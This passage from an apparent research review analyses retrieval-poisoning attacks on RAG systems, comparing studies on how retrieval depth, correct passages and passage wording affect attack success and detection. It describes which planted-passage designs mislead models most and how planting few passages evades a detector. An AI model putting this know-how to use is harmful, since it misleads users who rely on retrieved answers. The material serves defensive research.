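The second column of alarms matters more than the first. At k = 5, an alarm is 6.7 times as likely with planted passages as without them. At k = 10 it is only 1.7 times as likely, and at k = 20 only 1.2 times, so an alarm at k = 20 is almost no evidence of planted passages. Chen and colleagues explain that the thresholds stayed at four and three passages while the number of passages grew, which gave words more chances to recur by accident. They recommend setting the thresholds separately for each value of k, which would presumably remove some of the false alarms.

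It may not remove all of them, because genuine passages also agree with each other. In a separate test on 17 sets of genuine passages, each with at least three that supported the correct answer, TRACE raised a false alarm 39% of the time, compared with 13% on ordinary clean contexts. Retrieving more passages is likely to bring in more genuine passages that agree, and TRACE cannot distinguish a true shared answer from a false one.

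Detection also became about thirteen times slower as k went from five to twenty, although the number of passages only quadrupled. This is probably because the detector, TRACE, goes through all the retrieved passages again for each candidate phrase, and a larger context yields more candidates as well as more passages. The slowdown applies to this detector and does not indicate how much longer the model takes to answer.

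Chen and colleagues argue that the added genuine passages introduce competing evidence, which "may dilute or override" the planted content. They warn against taking the higher detection rate as a sign of a stronger attack. The dilution argument is plausible, but the appendix includes no measurement of dilution because they did not record how often the models gave the target answer at each retrieval depth.

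The same applies to a second test in the appendix, in which they kept k at five and reduced the number of planted passages. TRACE raised an alarm in 23% of contexts with three planted passages and 10% of those with one. The 10% rate is below the 13% false alarm rate on clean contexts, so at these settings the detector was useless against a single planted passage, as expected when it requires a phrase to appear in four passages. Lowering both thresholds to two raised the alarm rate for one planted passage to 68%, but TRACE identified the target answer in only 8% of cases, which suggests that most of the alarms had little to do with the attack. Chen and colleagues correctly point out that planting fewer passages also makes the attack less effective, but a single planted passage among five still succeeded fairly often against PaLM 2.

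Planting few passages therefore helps an attacker avoid this kind of detector, but an attacker who expects the system to retrieve many passages has a reason to plant more. Chen and colleagues add that the attacker cannot predict how many passages the system will retrieve. This uncertainty helps the operator somewhat, but planting too many passages does not make the attack less successful and mainly raises the risk that someone notices.

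Of the possible drawbacks of retrieving more passages, an operator would most want to know about any loss of accuracy when there is no attack. Accuracy could rise, because more passages are more likely to include one that contains the answer, or fall, because they also bring in more irrelevant material. Zou and colleagues report the unattacked system's accuracy only at k = 5. They do not report accuracy under attack at k = 50 either, so the 59% of questions on which the attack failed may include other wrong answers and replies in which the model said it did not know.

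Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with a larger context when they tested a possible defence. They retrieved three pairs using only the user's picture and three using only the text, and gave all six to the model. On 20 InfoSeek questions, this lowered the success of the dirty-label attack from 100% to 85% and of the clean-label attack from 95% to 65%. Without an attack, accuracy dropped from 95% to 60%. Poorer retrieval is the likely cause, since accuracy was only 35% when the system searched by picture alone and 15% by text alone. The test therefore shows little about how retrieving more pairs affects accuracy, which would require keeping the retriever the same and changing only k.

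## Genuine passages that state the correct answer

If any genuine passage weakened the attack, retrieving more passages would protect every question. If only answer-bearing passages (those that support the correct answer) weaken it, retrieving more helps only for questions where the collection holds enough of them.

### How many of the top five support the correct answer

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an unattacked system to retrieve five passages for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which passages supported the correct answer. Most questions had fewer than three such passages, and only a few had four. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a lower typical count, with only one of the top five passages correct for most Natural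 Questions items.

On these counts, three planted passages outnumber the answer-bearing ones for most questions, and two are enough when only one genuine passage contains the answer. Planted passages also displace genuine ones. With k at 5, three planted passages leave room for only two genuine ones, so they are the majority regardless of what the collection contains. If the model simply gave the answer found in most of the retrieved passages, the claim that success levels off after two or three planted passages would be correct, at least for systems that retrieve five.

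### The outnumbering claim

Zhang and colleagues write that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the retrieved passages include more planted passages than genuine ones that state the correct answer. They use this claim to motivate their own attack, CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted passage.

Taken literally, the claim means that a single PoisonedRAG passage can succeed only if none of the other four passages supports the correct answer. In the contexts that Zou and colleagues set by hand, one planted passage among five succeeded on 44% to 54% of questions when the attacker had no access to the retriever. About half of the questions would therefore have needed four genuine passages without the answer. That is possible but looks doubtful for HotpotQA, where the unattacked system answered 80% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded on 54%. At least 34% of the questions must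 have been in both groups. (PaLM 2 may have known some of those answers without reading them, so this is not proof.)

Zhang and colleagues' results for PoisonedRAG are harder to reconcile with their claim. They planted one passage per question, retrieved five and tested four OpenAI models. When the attacker had no access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions items, 60% to 83% of HotpotQA items and 55% to 69% of MS MARCO items. If the claim is right and most Natural Questions items have at least one correct passage in the top five, the attack should succeed on fewer than half of those items, plus a few where the planted passage pushed the only correct one out of fifth place.

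(These rates are higher than those of Zou and colleagues partly because of the scoring. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On MS MARCO it counted 69% of the PoisonedRAG attacks as successful, while a string search counted 58% and a human check 73%.)

A majority of planted passages does not guarantee success either, because two genuine passages among five could stop the attack. In the same hand-set contexts, the attack's success rate was 15 to 22 percentage points lower with three planted passages and two genuine ones than with five planted passages.

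The number of passages on each side evidently matters, but the results don't fit even the looser claim that the model follows the larger group and picks at random when the groups are equal. Suppose that a quarter of questions have no answer-bearing passage in context, half have one and a quarter have more. Under this rule, a single planted passage would succeed on 25% + 25% = 50% of questions, which is in the measured range. But the rule also predicts that three planted passages among five always succeed, and they sometimes fail.

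### Two planted passages with different company

An invented example shows how much the other passages can matter. Suppose the model receives five retrieved passages (k = 5), two of them planted. Each passage that states an answer adds one unit of support for that answer, the model's own memory adds one unit for the correct answer, and irrelevant passages add nothing. The model gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total support.

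If the three genuine passages are irrelevant, the target answer has two of three units, and the attack succeeds 67% of the time. If all three state the correct answer, the target answer has two of six units, and the success rate falls to 33%. The planted share is 40% in both cases, so a reader of a paper that reports only m/k cannot tell which case applies.

The same rule gives these success rates for other numbers of planted passages:

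| Planted passages among five | The rest irrelevant | The rest answer-bearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 5 | 83% | 83% |

In the middle column, the curve has nearly levelled off by three planted passages. In the right-hand column, it rises in a straight line to the same end point, because each new planted passage also removes a correct one. Real contexts mix genuine passages that state the correct answer with others that don't, and real models don't follow such a simple rule. The example still gives a reason to expect an early plateau when few genuine passages answer the question, and a late plateau or none when many do.

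### Five correct passages against one planted passage

Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this comparison as a defence they call correct knowledge expansion. They had GPT-4o-mini write five passages supporting the correct answer to each attacked question, added these to the collection, and raised k from 5 to 10.

With one PoisonedRAG passage planted per question, success fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA and from 69% to 17% on MS MARCO. (CorruptRAG's own passages lost less and stayed above 70% on all three sets.)

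The planted passage must have stayed in the context after the five passages were added. Before the defence, the retriever placed it in the top five for 97% to 100% of questions, and five new passages can push it down by at most five places, which leaves it in the top ten. The four genuine passages retrieved with it also remained, for the same reason. The context therefore contained everything it had before plus five more passages, so the drop is due entirely to dilution.

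Zhang and colleagues do not report PoisonedRAG's success at k = 10 without the added passages, so some of the drop could have come from retrieving five more passages of any kind. Results on the second benchmark suggest that this share of the drop is small.

### What happens when the whole collection has more correct passages

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested thirteen attacks on five question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ. It also made two harder versions of each set by adding generated passages containing the correct answer, five per question in the medium version and thirty in the large one. The system retrieved five passages with Contriever and answered with GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the replies. Each category of attack had 100 questions, none of which the system had answered with the target answer before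 the attack.

Seven of the thirteen attacks aim at a chosen wrong answer. The table covers six of them and averages over the five question sets. The prompt-injection passages contain instructions to the model. AGGD searches for wording that the retriever will score highly. Both CorruptRAG attacks dismiss the correct answer as outdated, CorruptRAG-AS with a fixed formula and CorruptRAG-AK in ordinary prose. The last two columns give the average number of planted passages among the five retrieved, which follows from the benchmark's retrieval scores if the attacker planted five. (Some of those scores are a perfect 1.00, which requires exactly five planted passages when k is 5.)

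| Attack | Success, original sets | Success, 5 correct passages added | Success, 30 added | Planted in context, original sets | Planted in context, 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no retriever access | 76% | 23% | 6% | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever access | 76% | 24% | 10% | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Prompt injection, retriever access | 97% | 19% | 6% | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| AGGD | 71% | 9% | 3% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
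| CorruptRAG-AS | 90% | 11% | 1% | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 94% | 55% | 25% | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Every attack became much less successful, and only CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded more than half the time overall on the medium sets. Its success rate on those sets ranged from 47% on HotpotQA to 66% on MS MARCO. On the large sets, it was 44% on MS MARCO but only 12% on HotpotQA.

These drops are only partly due to dilution, because the added passages closely match the question and so also displace planted ones. The clearest case is CorruptRAG-AS on the medium sets, where an average of only 0.3 of its five planted passages reached the model. At least two thirds of the questions therefore had none in context, and the attack's 11% success rate is not much below the most it could achieve with so few passages retrieved. This low rate reflects poor retrieval and does not indicate that the model had become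 less likely to follow planted passages.

The two effects can be partly separated for PoisonedRAG. In all six series from Zou and colleagues, the success rate with m planted passages among five was at least m/5 of the rate with five, and with one planted passage it was well over a fifth. If this also holds for GPT-4o-mini, and if the added passages only took places, the success rate should not fall by a larger proportion than the number of planted passages in context. On the medium version of Natural Questions, 48% of the PoisonedRAG passages made without retriever access were still in context. The success rate on the original set was 62%, so under these assumptions it should have been at least 0.48 × 62% = 30% on the medium version, but the measured rate was 11%.

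The same calculation for all five sets, for the two attacks that kept about half of their places, gives:

| Question set | PoisonedRAG, least expected | PoisonedRAG, measured | CorruptRAG-AK, least expected | CorruptRAG-AK, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30% | 11% | 35% | 50% |
| HotpotQA | 41% | 20% | 36% | 47% |
| MS MARCO | 46% | 30% | 66% | 66% |
| SQuAD | 40% | 21% | 49% | 65% |
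| BoolQ | 34% | 35% | 50% | 48% |

On four of the five sets, PoisonedRAG did 16 to 21 points worse than lost places alone would explain, so the correct passages must also have changed how the model responded to the planted ones that remained. On the fifth, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the measured rate is almost the same as the minimum, so the calculation neither shows dilution nor rules it out.

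CorruptRAG-AK, by contrast, did about as well as the minimum or better on every set, so the loss of places could account for its whole decline. On average it had as many planted passages in context as PoisonedRAG, but it succeeded on 55% of questions, compared with 23% for PoisonedRAG. A genuine passage that states the correct answer seems to be strong evidence against a planted passage that only states a different answer, but weaker evidence against one that also gives a reason to discount the correct answer.

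(Comparisons between studies are less safe than comparisons within this one. Five PoisonedRAG passages got only 62% on the original Natural Questions set here, compared with 97% against PaLM 2 in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues got 69% from one such passage with GPT-4o-mini, the model used here. The benchmark attributes its lower rates to differences in the model settings, and its questions were also different.)

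### Deeper retrieval with few or many correct passages

The benchmark's separate test of k, the number of passages retrieved, comes closest to showing whether irrelevant passages dilute the attack. On the original Natural Questions set, most attacks remained highly effective at every k tested. The benchmark paper attributes this to the small number of correct passages available, which meant that raising k mostly added irrelevant ones.

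On the expanded sets, a larger k brought more of the planted passages back into the context, but it also added correct passages, so most attacks did not become more effective. The two CorruptRAG attacks did become more effective on the medium version of Natural Questions, where the effect of the returning planted passages evidently outweighed that of the additional correct ones.

This makes it unlikely that irrelevant passages do much to protect GPT-4o-mini, though they may have some effect on other models. Zou and colleagues measured a drop against PaLM 2 at k = 50, but they did not count how many of the 45 genuine passages in that test supported the correct answer, so a few that did could have caused most of the drop.

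The benchmark's ablation studies also vary the language model, the retriever and the similarity score, but not N, so they don't show how many more planted passages would cancel the effect of five correct ones. The attacker would need some extra passages just to regain the lost places, and perhaps more to restore the original success rate.

The benchmark may exaggerate how many places the planted passages lose, because it ranks passages by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, whereas Zou and colleagues used the dot product. In the benchmark's comparison of the two, the dot product left the system more vulnerable, especially to attackers with access to the retriever.

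The benchmark suggests that adding relevant content to a collection could make a system more robust without any dedicated defence. This is plausible, but the test favoured the operator by adding correct passages for exactly the questions under attack, which an operator seldom knows in advance. Ordinary collections repeat well-known facts many times, which should already give some protection. But an attacker can choose a question whose answer appears in only one document, which is a much easier target.

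### Controlled mixtures of right and wrong documents

In all of these experiments, the retriever affected what the model read. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, instead assembled the documents themselves. Their dataset, RAMDocs, contains 500 ambiguous questions, such as what year Michael Jordan was born, which has different answers for the basketball player and a professor of the same name. Each question comes with 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a correct answer and the rest are false or irrelevant. They made each false document by replacing the correct answer in a real document with a plausible wrong answer.

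One experiment used 200 questions that each had two correct answers, with one document supporting each answer. One, two or three documents supporting a wrong answer were then added, and Llama 3.3 70B read all the documents together. Its score fell by 46% as the number of false documents increased. The correct documents were always included, so the drop cannot be due to displacement, whereas it can be in the experiments with a fixed k.

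A reply counted as correct only if it gave both correct answers and no false one, so a model that listed all three answers failed, as did one that gave only the false answer. The test shows that two correct documents do not reliably keep a false answer out of the reply, but the 46% is not an attack success rate because it does not measure how often the false answer replaced the correct ones.

A companion experiment gives better evidence about the effect of document numbers alone. Wang and colleagues took another 200 questions with two correct answers and used no false documents. One answer always had a single document, while the other had one, two or three. The score fell by at most 8%. They attribute the drop to the model favouring the better-supported answer and leaving out the other, so even at three documents to one, the model seldom left out the less-supported answer. The model could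 report both answers here, though, and numbers may carry more weight when a model has to choose one.

Models also differ in how much they benefit from a correct document beside a false one. Wang and colleagues tested this on part of the FaithEval dataset, using questions that have a single correct answer and documents that disagree about it. GPT-4o-mini answered 31% of the questions correctly without documents and 21% with them. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 27% either way, and Qwen 2.5 72B improved from 26% to 39% with the documents.

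*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) introduces GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the accompanying facts from a knowledge graph, which may be right, missing, wrong or a mixture of right and wrong. The existing methods it compares do well with right facts or with wrong ones, but not with both. GRACE varies the kind of evidence but not the amount, so it cannot show how many correct passages are needed to offset each planted one.

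## One planted passage among more and more genuine ones

When an attacker plants only one passage and it is retrieved, raising k adds only genuine passages, so the planted share of the context falls from 20% at k = 5 to 5% at k = 20. Yet some single passages lose hardly any of their influence, even though a single passage should be the easiest attack to dilute if dilution depended only on numbers.

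Zhurekbay and colleagues report the most complete measurements. Their attacker knows the question and its correct answer, has no access to the retriever, the model or the rest of the collection, and may add one passage of at most 100 words. In their attack, DenialRAG, this passage names the correct answer, denies it and gives an invented reason why earlier sources got it wrong. Earlier attacks mostly avoided the correct answer, presumably because mentioning it might prompt the model to give the answer it learned in training.

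Contriever retrieved five passages, and eight models from four vendors answered from them with no defence in place. Zhurekbay and colleagues attacked 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO and scored the replies with a string search. Their results are answer-flip rates, so they cover only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. (Which questions a system gets right depends partly on its model, so the eight models may not all have faced the same hundred.)

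### Five kinds of passage

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four earlier attacks, each limited to one passage. The PoisonedRAG passage asserts the target answer without support. AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues introduced in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), backs the target answer with fabricated experts or institutions. CorruptRAG-AK presents the correct answer as outdated, and PIA-direct resembles an instruction to the model. The table gives the answer-flip rate on Natural Questions in percent.

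| Model | Bare assertion | Instruction | Invented authority | Correct answer outdated | Correct answer denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 50 | 87 | 77 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 84 | 83 | 66 | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 86 | 73 | 79 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 84 | 65 | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 41 | 51 | 44 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 92 | 60 | 82 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 54 | 38 | 76 | 44 |
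| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49 | 34 | 48 | 60 | 60 |

A bare assertion succeeded on 33% to 68% of these questions, depending on the model. The range was 44% to 73% on HotpotQA and 25% to 61% on MS MARCO. GPT-4o was the hardest model to mislead on all three sets. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both gave the target answer more often, so newer models were not reliably more resistant.

A bare assertion averages 49% across all eight models and three sets, the same average that Zou and colleagues got from PaLM 2 with one planted passage among five and no access to the retriever. The match is partly coincidence, because the PaLM 2 figure includes questions the system already got wrong. Still, there is no sign that the typical starting point of the curve has dropped much with newer models.

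That starting point depends heavily on what the passage contains. For the first four models in the table, the average over the three question sets rose from 55% with a bare assertion to 84% with a denial. On PaLM 2, a second bare passage added 22 points on average and a third added another 15. So changing the content raised the average for these four models by roughly as much as adding one or two more planted passages would, though the comparison is loose.

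A narrower test supports the same interpretation. Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial from their own passages and changed nothing else. Averaged over four models, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 59% on Natural Questions, from 77% to 64% on HotpotQA and from 70% to 52% on MS MARCO.

The denial helped much less against the other four models, where it worked in 53% of cases on average, compared with 43% for a bare assertion. It didn't help on GPT-5.5, where it worked in 44%, 44% and 31% of cases on the three sets, compared with 46%, 46% and 30% for the bare assertion. But presenting the correct answer as outdated worked on GPT-5.5 in 76%, 91% and 69% of cases. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can check a flat contradiction against its memory, but can't use its memory to check whether a fact has changed since training. This is plausible, but they did not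 test it, and GPT-5.2 followed the denial much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The same kind of passage can also succeed at different rates in different studies. Chang and colleagues, who likewise planted one passage among five retrieved, report that AuthChain succeeded against GPT-4o on 81% of questions from Natural Questions, 88% from HotpotQA and 84% from MS MARCO. Zhurekbay and colleagues got 51%, 67% and 38%. The success rates of bare assertions differed far less between the two studies, by 11, 10 and 0 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The AuthChain passages may have been less persuasive in Zhurekbay and colleagues' study.

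The supposed plateau at two or three planted passages may depend on how often a single passage already succeeds. With Mistral 7B, one denial passage succeeded on 94% of HotpotQA questions, so a plot of success rate against the number of planted passages would look flat from the start. With GPT-4o, the same attack succeeded on 61%, so further passages could still make a large difference.

### Up to nineteen genuine passages beside it

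For the depth test, Zhurekbay and colleagues used Natural Questions and two of the eight models. They put each question's DenialRAG passage into the context and filled the remaining k − 1 places with passages retrieved from the clean collection.

| k | Planted share | Success, Mistral 7B | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 33% | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 89% | 88% |
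| 10 | 10% | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 5% | 93% | 83% |

Success barely changed even though the planted share fell by a factor of twenty. Mistral's rate rose by six points. Llama's fell by seven between k = 3 and k = 20, which is within the margin of about nine points that would apply if the two rates came from separate samples of questions. A modest decline for Llama remains possible, but these results rule out one like Zou and colleagues saw in PaLM 2, from 99% to 41% on HotpotQA at a planted share of 10%.

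At k = 1 the model receives no genuine passages, yet the attack still failed on 13 or 14 questions in a hundred. Most of the failures at larger k therefore probably have little to do with the added passages either. The model may answer some questions from what it learned in training, and some replies may express the target answer in words that the string search misses.

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested the planted passage in each position of a five-passage context. From first position to last, the attack's success rate was 93%, 93%, 94%, 95% and 93% for Mistral and 92%, 89%, 89%, 90% and 93% for Llama. Neither model shows a trend, so the attack does not rely on the passage coming first. Five passages make a short context, though, and the success rate might be different for a passage in the middle of twenty.

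The two tests also gave slightly different results. With the same questions and planted passages, Mistral scored at least 93% at every position in a context of five, but only 89% at k = 5 in the depth test. This gap gives a rough idea of how much the figures can vary between runs, and it is about as large as most of the changes in the depth table.

String matching could also hide some dilution, because it overcounts replies that mention both answers, and a DenialRAG passage contains both. The overcount could grow with k if replies based on more genuine passages more often describe the disagreement and then favor the correct answer. Accidental matches seem to be a smaller problem. When Dahal and Xiong removed all five planted passages from 90 newly successful attacks on Natural Questions, the target answer disappeared from 87 of the replies.

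For a single planted passage, the formula for overall success shortens to

S(1, k) = r(1; 1, k) × g(1, k) + r(0; 1, k) × g(0, k)

Zhurekbay and colleagues placed the passage in the context, which set r(1; 1, k) to 1 at every depth. Their table therefore measures only the model's response, g(1, k), and not exposure. In a real system, the planted passage might miss the top five but be retrieved at k = 20, so S could rise even if g stayed flat. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), which tests single planted passages at k = 5, separately reports the share of questions whose planted passage was retrieved, the success rate given retrieval, and the overall success rate. A depth test that reported those three numbers at each k would show how much exposure and the model's response each contribute to S.

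The choice of models also limits the result. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are the smallest models named in the study and the two that DenialRAG worked best against on Natural Questions. Results on them don't show how GPT-5.5, which followed the denial on 44% of questions at k = 5, would respond to fifteen more genuine passages.

### Retrieving up to a hundred passages

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, tested much greater retrieval depths. Their single planted passage acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that supposedly made it obsolete, and attributes the target answer to a series of authorities. It combines elements of CorruptRAG and AuthChain. They attacked 100 questions per set at k = 5 against four models with between four and eight billion parameters, and a language model judged the replies. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among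 the four models.

| Planted passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (bare assertion) | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The ranking agrees with the results above in that a bare assertion does much worse than a passage that also explains away the correct answer or cites support for its claim. But the rates for bare assertions are lower than elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, gave the target answer on 30% of Natural Questions items here and on 56% in the DenialRAG study. The judge accounts for some of this, since it rejects replies that mention the target answer only to dispute it. (Three annotators checked 300 of its verdicts, and their majority agreed with it on 285.)

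Lu and colleagues then raised k to 10, 20, 50 and 100 for ToxicRAG, AuthChain and CorruptRAG-AS, using Llama 3 8B. They present the results as curves and conclude only that the change in success differed between attacks. They do not claim to know why, and they warn that at large k the context may have been cut off before the model read all of it.

The test's design makes even those curves hard to interpret. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 genuine passages that belonged to their test questions and the 100 planted ones, rather than the full 2.7 million passages. Nearly half of the indexed passages were therefore false, and retrieving 100 passages meant retrieving nearly half of the index.

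Most of these planted passages were aimed at other questions, but many still reached the context. In the main test at k = 5, ToxicRAG's planted passages filled 47% of the places on Natural Questions. That is an average of 2.35 per question, of which at most one was written for that question. The model therefore received about 2.65 genuine passages on average, compared with four in an ordinary test with one planted passage. The passages planted for other questions didn't supply the correct answer, though they may not have supported the target answer either.

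Lu and colleagues note a related limitation of their retrieval measures, which count a hit when any planted passage is retrieved, even one meant for a different question. The hit rate on Natural Questions was 100% for every attack, but this does not show that the model always saw the passage planted for the question it was answering. The measures therefore cannot show how often the model saw the right passage in the DenialRAG depth test, where that information is missing.

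On MS MARCO, where they indexed 9,139 genuine passages, the results allow a rough estimate of how often each attack succeeded once its passage was retrieved. At least one planted passage was among the five retrieved for 66% of the ToxicRAG questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. If it succeeded only when the right planted passage was retrieved, it succeeded at least 61/66 = 92% of the time when that passage was retrieved. The same calculation for bare assertions, which had a hit rate of 88%, gives at least 39% to 49%, depending on the model. The main obstacle on this set was apparently retrieval for ToxicRAG and persuading the model for bare assertions. Retrieving more passages would help ToxicRAG more than bare assertions if it brought in more of the missing planted passages.

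Results also varied between runs. In a separate comparison of retrievers, Lu and colleagues again ran ToxicRAG against Llama 3 8B with their standard retriever and k = 5. Success was 71%, 70% and 56% on the three sets, compared with 88%, 80% and 62% in the main test under nominally identical settings. The 17-point gap on Natural Questions is too large to be ordinary sampling error. The questions may have differed, because the program did not fix its first random selection. Each point on the depth curves also comes from a single run, so only large changes along the curves would mean much.

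### When genuine passages fail to dilute

None of these depth tests separates the effect of the planted passage's content from the effect of the genuine passages' content. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested only their own passage at different depths, with no bare assertion for comparison. They also used Natural Questions, where few of the top passages usually support the correct answer. Most of the nineteen genuine passages at k = 20 may therefore have contained no evidence against the false claim, so even a bare assertion might have succeeded.

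Two experiments with correct passages give firmer evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that adding five correct passages stopped most attacks that used a single PoisonedRAG passage. It stopped far fewer attacks that used a CorruptRAG passage, which gives the model a reason to disregard the correct answer.

Chang and colleagues directly controlled the ratio of documents containing the correct answer to planted documents, testing 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1. Some planted documents were plain, and others included a claim of backing from an authority. The figures are attack success rates.

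| Model | Planted document | 1 correct to 1 planted | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | plain | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | with authority | 71.7% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | plain | 41.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4 | with authority | 55.4% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | with authority | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |

On average, the success rate of the plain documents fell from 32% to 9%, a drop of almost three quarters. The rate for documents with authority fell from 61% to 45%, a drop of about a quarter, all of it between the first mixture and the second. Correct documents therefore diluted both kinds, but those with authority much less.

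The wording of the correct documents also affects accuracy. In a companion test, Chang and colleagues rewrote correct documents so that each laid out its evidence as a complete chain, and presented them alongside false ones. With equal numbers of correct and false documents, the models answered correctly 88% of the time using the rewritten versions and 80% using the originals. With three false documents for each correct one, the figures were about 83% and 73%. An operator therefore gains more from genuine passages that answer the question fully than from fragments that happen to mention the answer.

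A small extension of the earlier invented rule, in which the model's memory and each passage that states an answer add one unit of support, shows how these pieces fit together. Let the planted passage also multiply all support for the correct answer by a factor d, between 0 and 1. With c answer-bearing passages in the context, the attack succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + d × (1 + c))

| Answer-bearing passages (c) | Bare assertion (d = 1) | Passage that discredits the correct answer (d = 0.1) |
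|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% |
| 9 | 9% | 50% |

The formula omits the depth k because irrelevant passages add no support to either side. A flat curve out to k = 20 can therefore mean that c hardly grew, that d is close to zero, or some of both. The formula is too simple to predict real rates. If each mixture in Chang and colleagues' test held one planted document, the formula would give 33%, 25% and 20% for plain planted documents, while the measured averages were 32%, 13% and 9%. Correct documents that agree with each other seem to have more influence than their number alone would suggest.

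Retrieving more passages thus helps little when few of the extra ones state the correct answer, and it may also help little when the planted passage has given the model a reason to distrust those that do. Dahal and Xiong used 311 HotpotQA questions to test an attack that produces the wrong answer only when the model combines the planted passage with true information from a genuine one. A larger k could help this kind of attack by retrieving the genuine passage it needs.

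## When deeper retrieval lets a planted passage in

In Zou and colleagues' experiment, attack success fell beyond k = 5 because the retriever had already returned nearly all the planted passages, so retrieving more added mostly genuine ones. But deeper retrieval can help an attack when a planted passage ranks lower. For example, a planted passage ranked fourth reaches the model at k = 5 but not at k = 3.

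### Exposure by depth

If the highest-ranked planted passage for a question has rank R, then

exposure at depth k = probability that R ≤ k

A larger k can never lower this probability. (In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), exposure goes by the name "top-k attack success rate", although it does not involve any answers.)

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, measured exposure at several retrieval depths in LightRAG, the graph-based system that He attacked with false building rules. They planted one text per question in a collection of cancer treatment guidelines. LightRAG can search either summaries of whole regions of its graph (global search) or individual entries (local search).

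| Search | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 5.2% | 21.4% | 39.3% | 78.2% |
| Local | 4.9% | 20.8% | 38.1% | 69.1% |

With global search, 57% of the planted texts ranked between fourth and tenth. An operator who kept three results would have shut out nearly four in five of them, while one who kept ten would have let nearly four in five in. (These results come from a graph, so ten of them are not equivalent to ten passages.)

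By contrast, retrieving more than five passages could hardly increase exposure to the single PoisonedRAG passages that Zhang and colleagues planted, because nearly all of them were already in the top five.

### How success can rise and then fall

Suppose the top ten passages for one question include two planted ones, ranked fourth and fifth, and four that contain the correct answer, ranked second, seventh, ninth and tenth. The other four are irrelevant. The table applies the invented rule used earlier, in which the model's memory adds one unit of support for an answer, and so does each passage that states one.

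| k | Planted passages in context | Answer-bearing passages in context | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 29% |

Retrieving more passages helps the attacker as k rises from 2 to 3 and then 5, but hurts the attacker as k rises from 5 to 10. A test limited to either range would miss this reversal.

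By the earlier formula, the success rate of a single planted passage is roughly its exposure multiplied by g(1, k), the success rate once the passage is in context. Deeper retrieval therefore raises success if exposure grows by a larger factor than g shrinks. In LightRAG's global search, exposure doubled between the top five and the top ten, so g would have to fall by half to cancel the increase. If exposure is already 97%, it can grow by a factor of only 1.03, so even slight dilution would lower success.

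Unlike the depth test by Zhurekbay and colleagues, a study that leaves the choice of passages to the retriever measures both effects together.

### The factorial study

Pereira and colleagues ran such a study at shallow depths, where a change in k is most likely to let in a planted passage that the retriever had missed. They tested every combination of these settings:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
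| Question set | HotpotQA, MS MARCO |
| Retriever | BM25, BGE, graph-based |
| Retrieval depth | k = 2, 3, 5 |
| Databases | one, poisoned; two, one of them poisoned; two, both poisoned |
| Document splitting | pieces of 512 or 768 tokens, overlapping by 64 or 100 |
| Language model | Llama 4 Scout, gpt-oss-120b |

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 configurations. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. BGE compares vectors, as Contriever does, and the graph-based retriever follows links between related documents. The planted passages gave the target answer in a neutral, encyclopaedic tone and did not mention the correct one. Each poisoned database apparently contained one planted passage per question.

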